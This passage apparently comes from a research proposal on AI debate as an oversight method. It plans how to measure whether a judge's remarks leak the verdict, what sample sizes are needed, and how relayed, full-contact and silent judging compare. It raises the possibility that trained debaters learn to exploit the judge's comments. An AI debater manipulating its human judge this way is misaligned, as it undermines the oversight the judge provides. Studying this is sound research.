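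A judge's remark can predict the verdict because the debate has already persuaded the judge, and a remark made after the last speech is no use to a debater. The researchers should therefore calculate D from the remarks available before each speech. They should also test whether the model can predict the judge's survey answers, which record the judge's values before the debate. A low D wouldn't prove that the debaters had learned nothing, because a better model might find clues this one missed.

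The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 70% of verdicts agree with the full hearing in one condition and 75% in another. By the sample-size formula used earlier, reliably detecting that difference would take about 1,250 verdicts per condition, or 5,000 across all four, and more if the same judges and questions recur often.

If relayed debates agreed with the full hearing as often as full-contact debates did, with a much lower D, judges could use the relay and lose little. Full contact might beat silence when debaters had trained on silent judges but do worse than silence when they had trained for contact. That would mean the judge's comments are useful in themselves but training teaches debaters to exploit them. A relay would then be worth using only if it still beat silence after debaters had trained against it.
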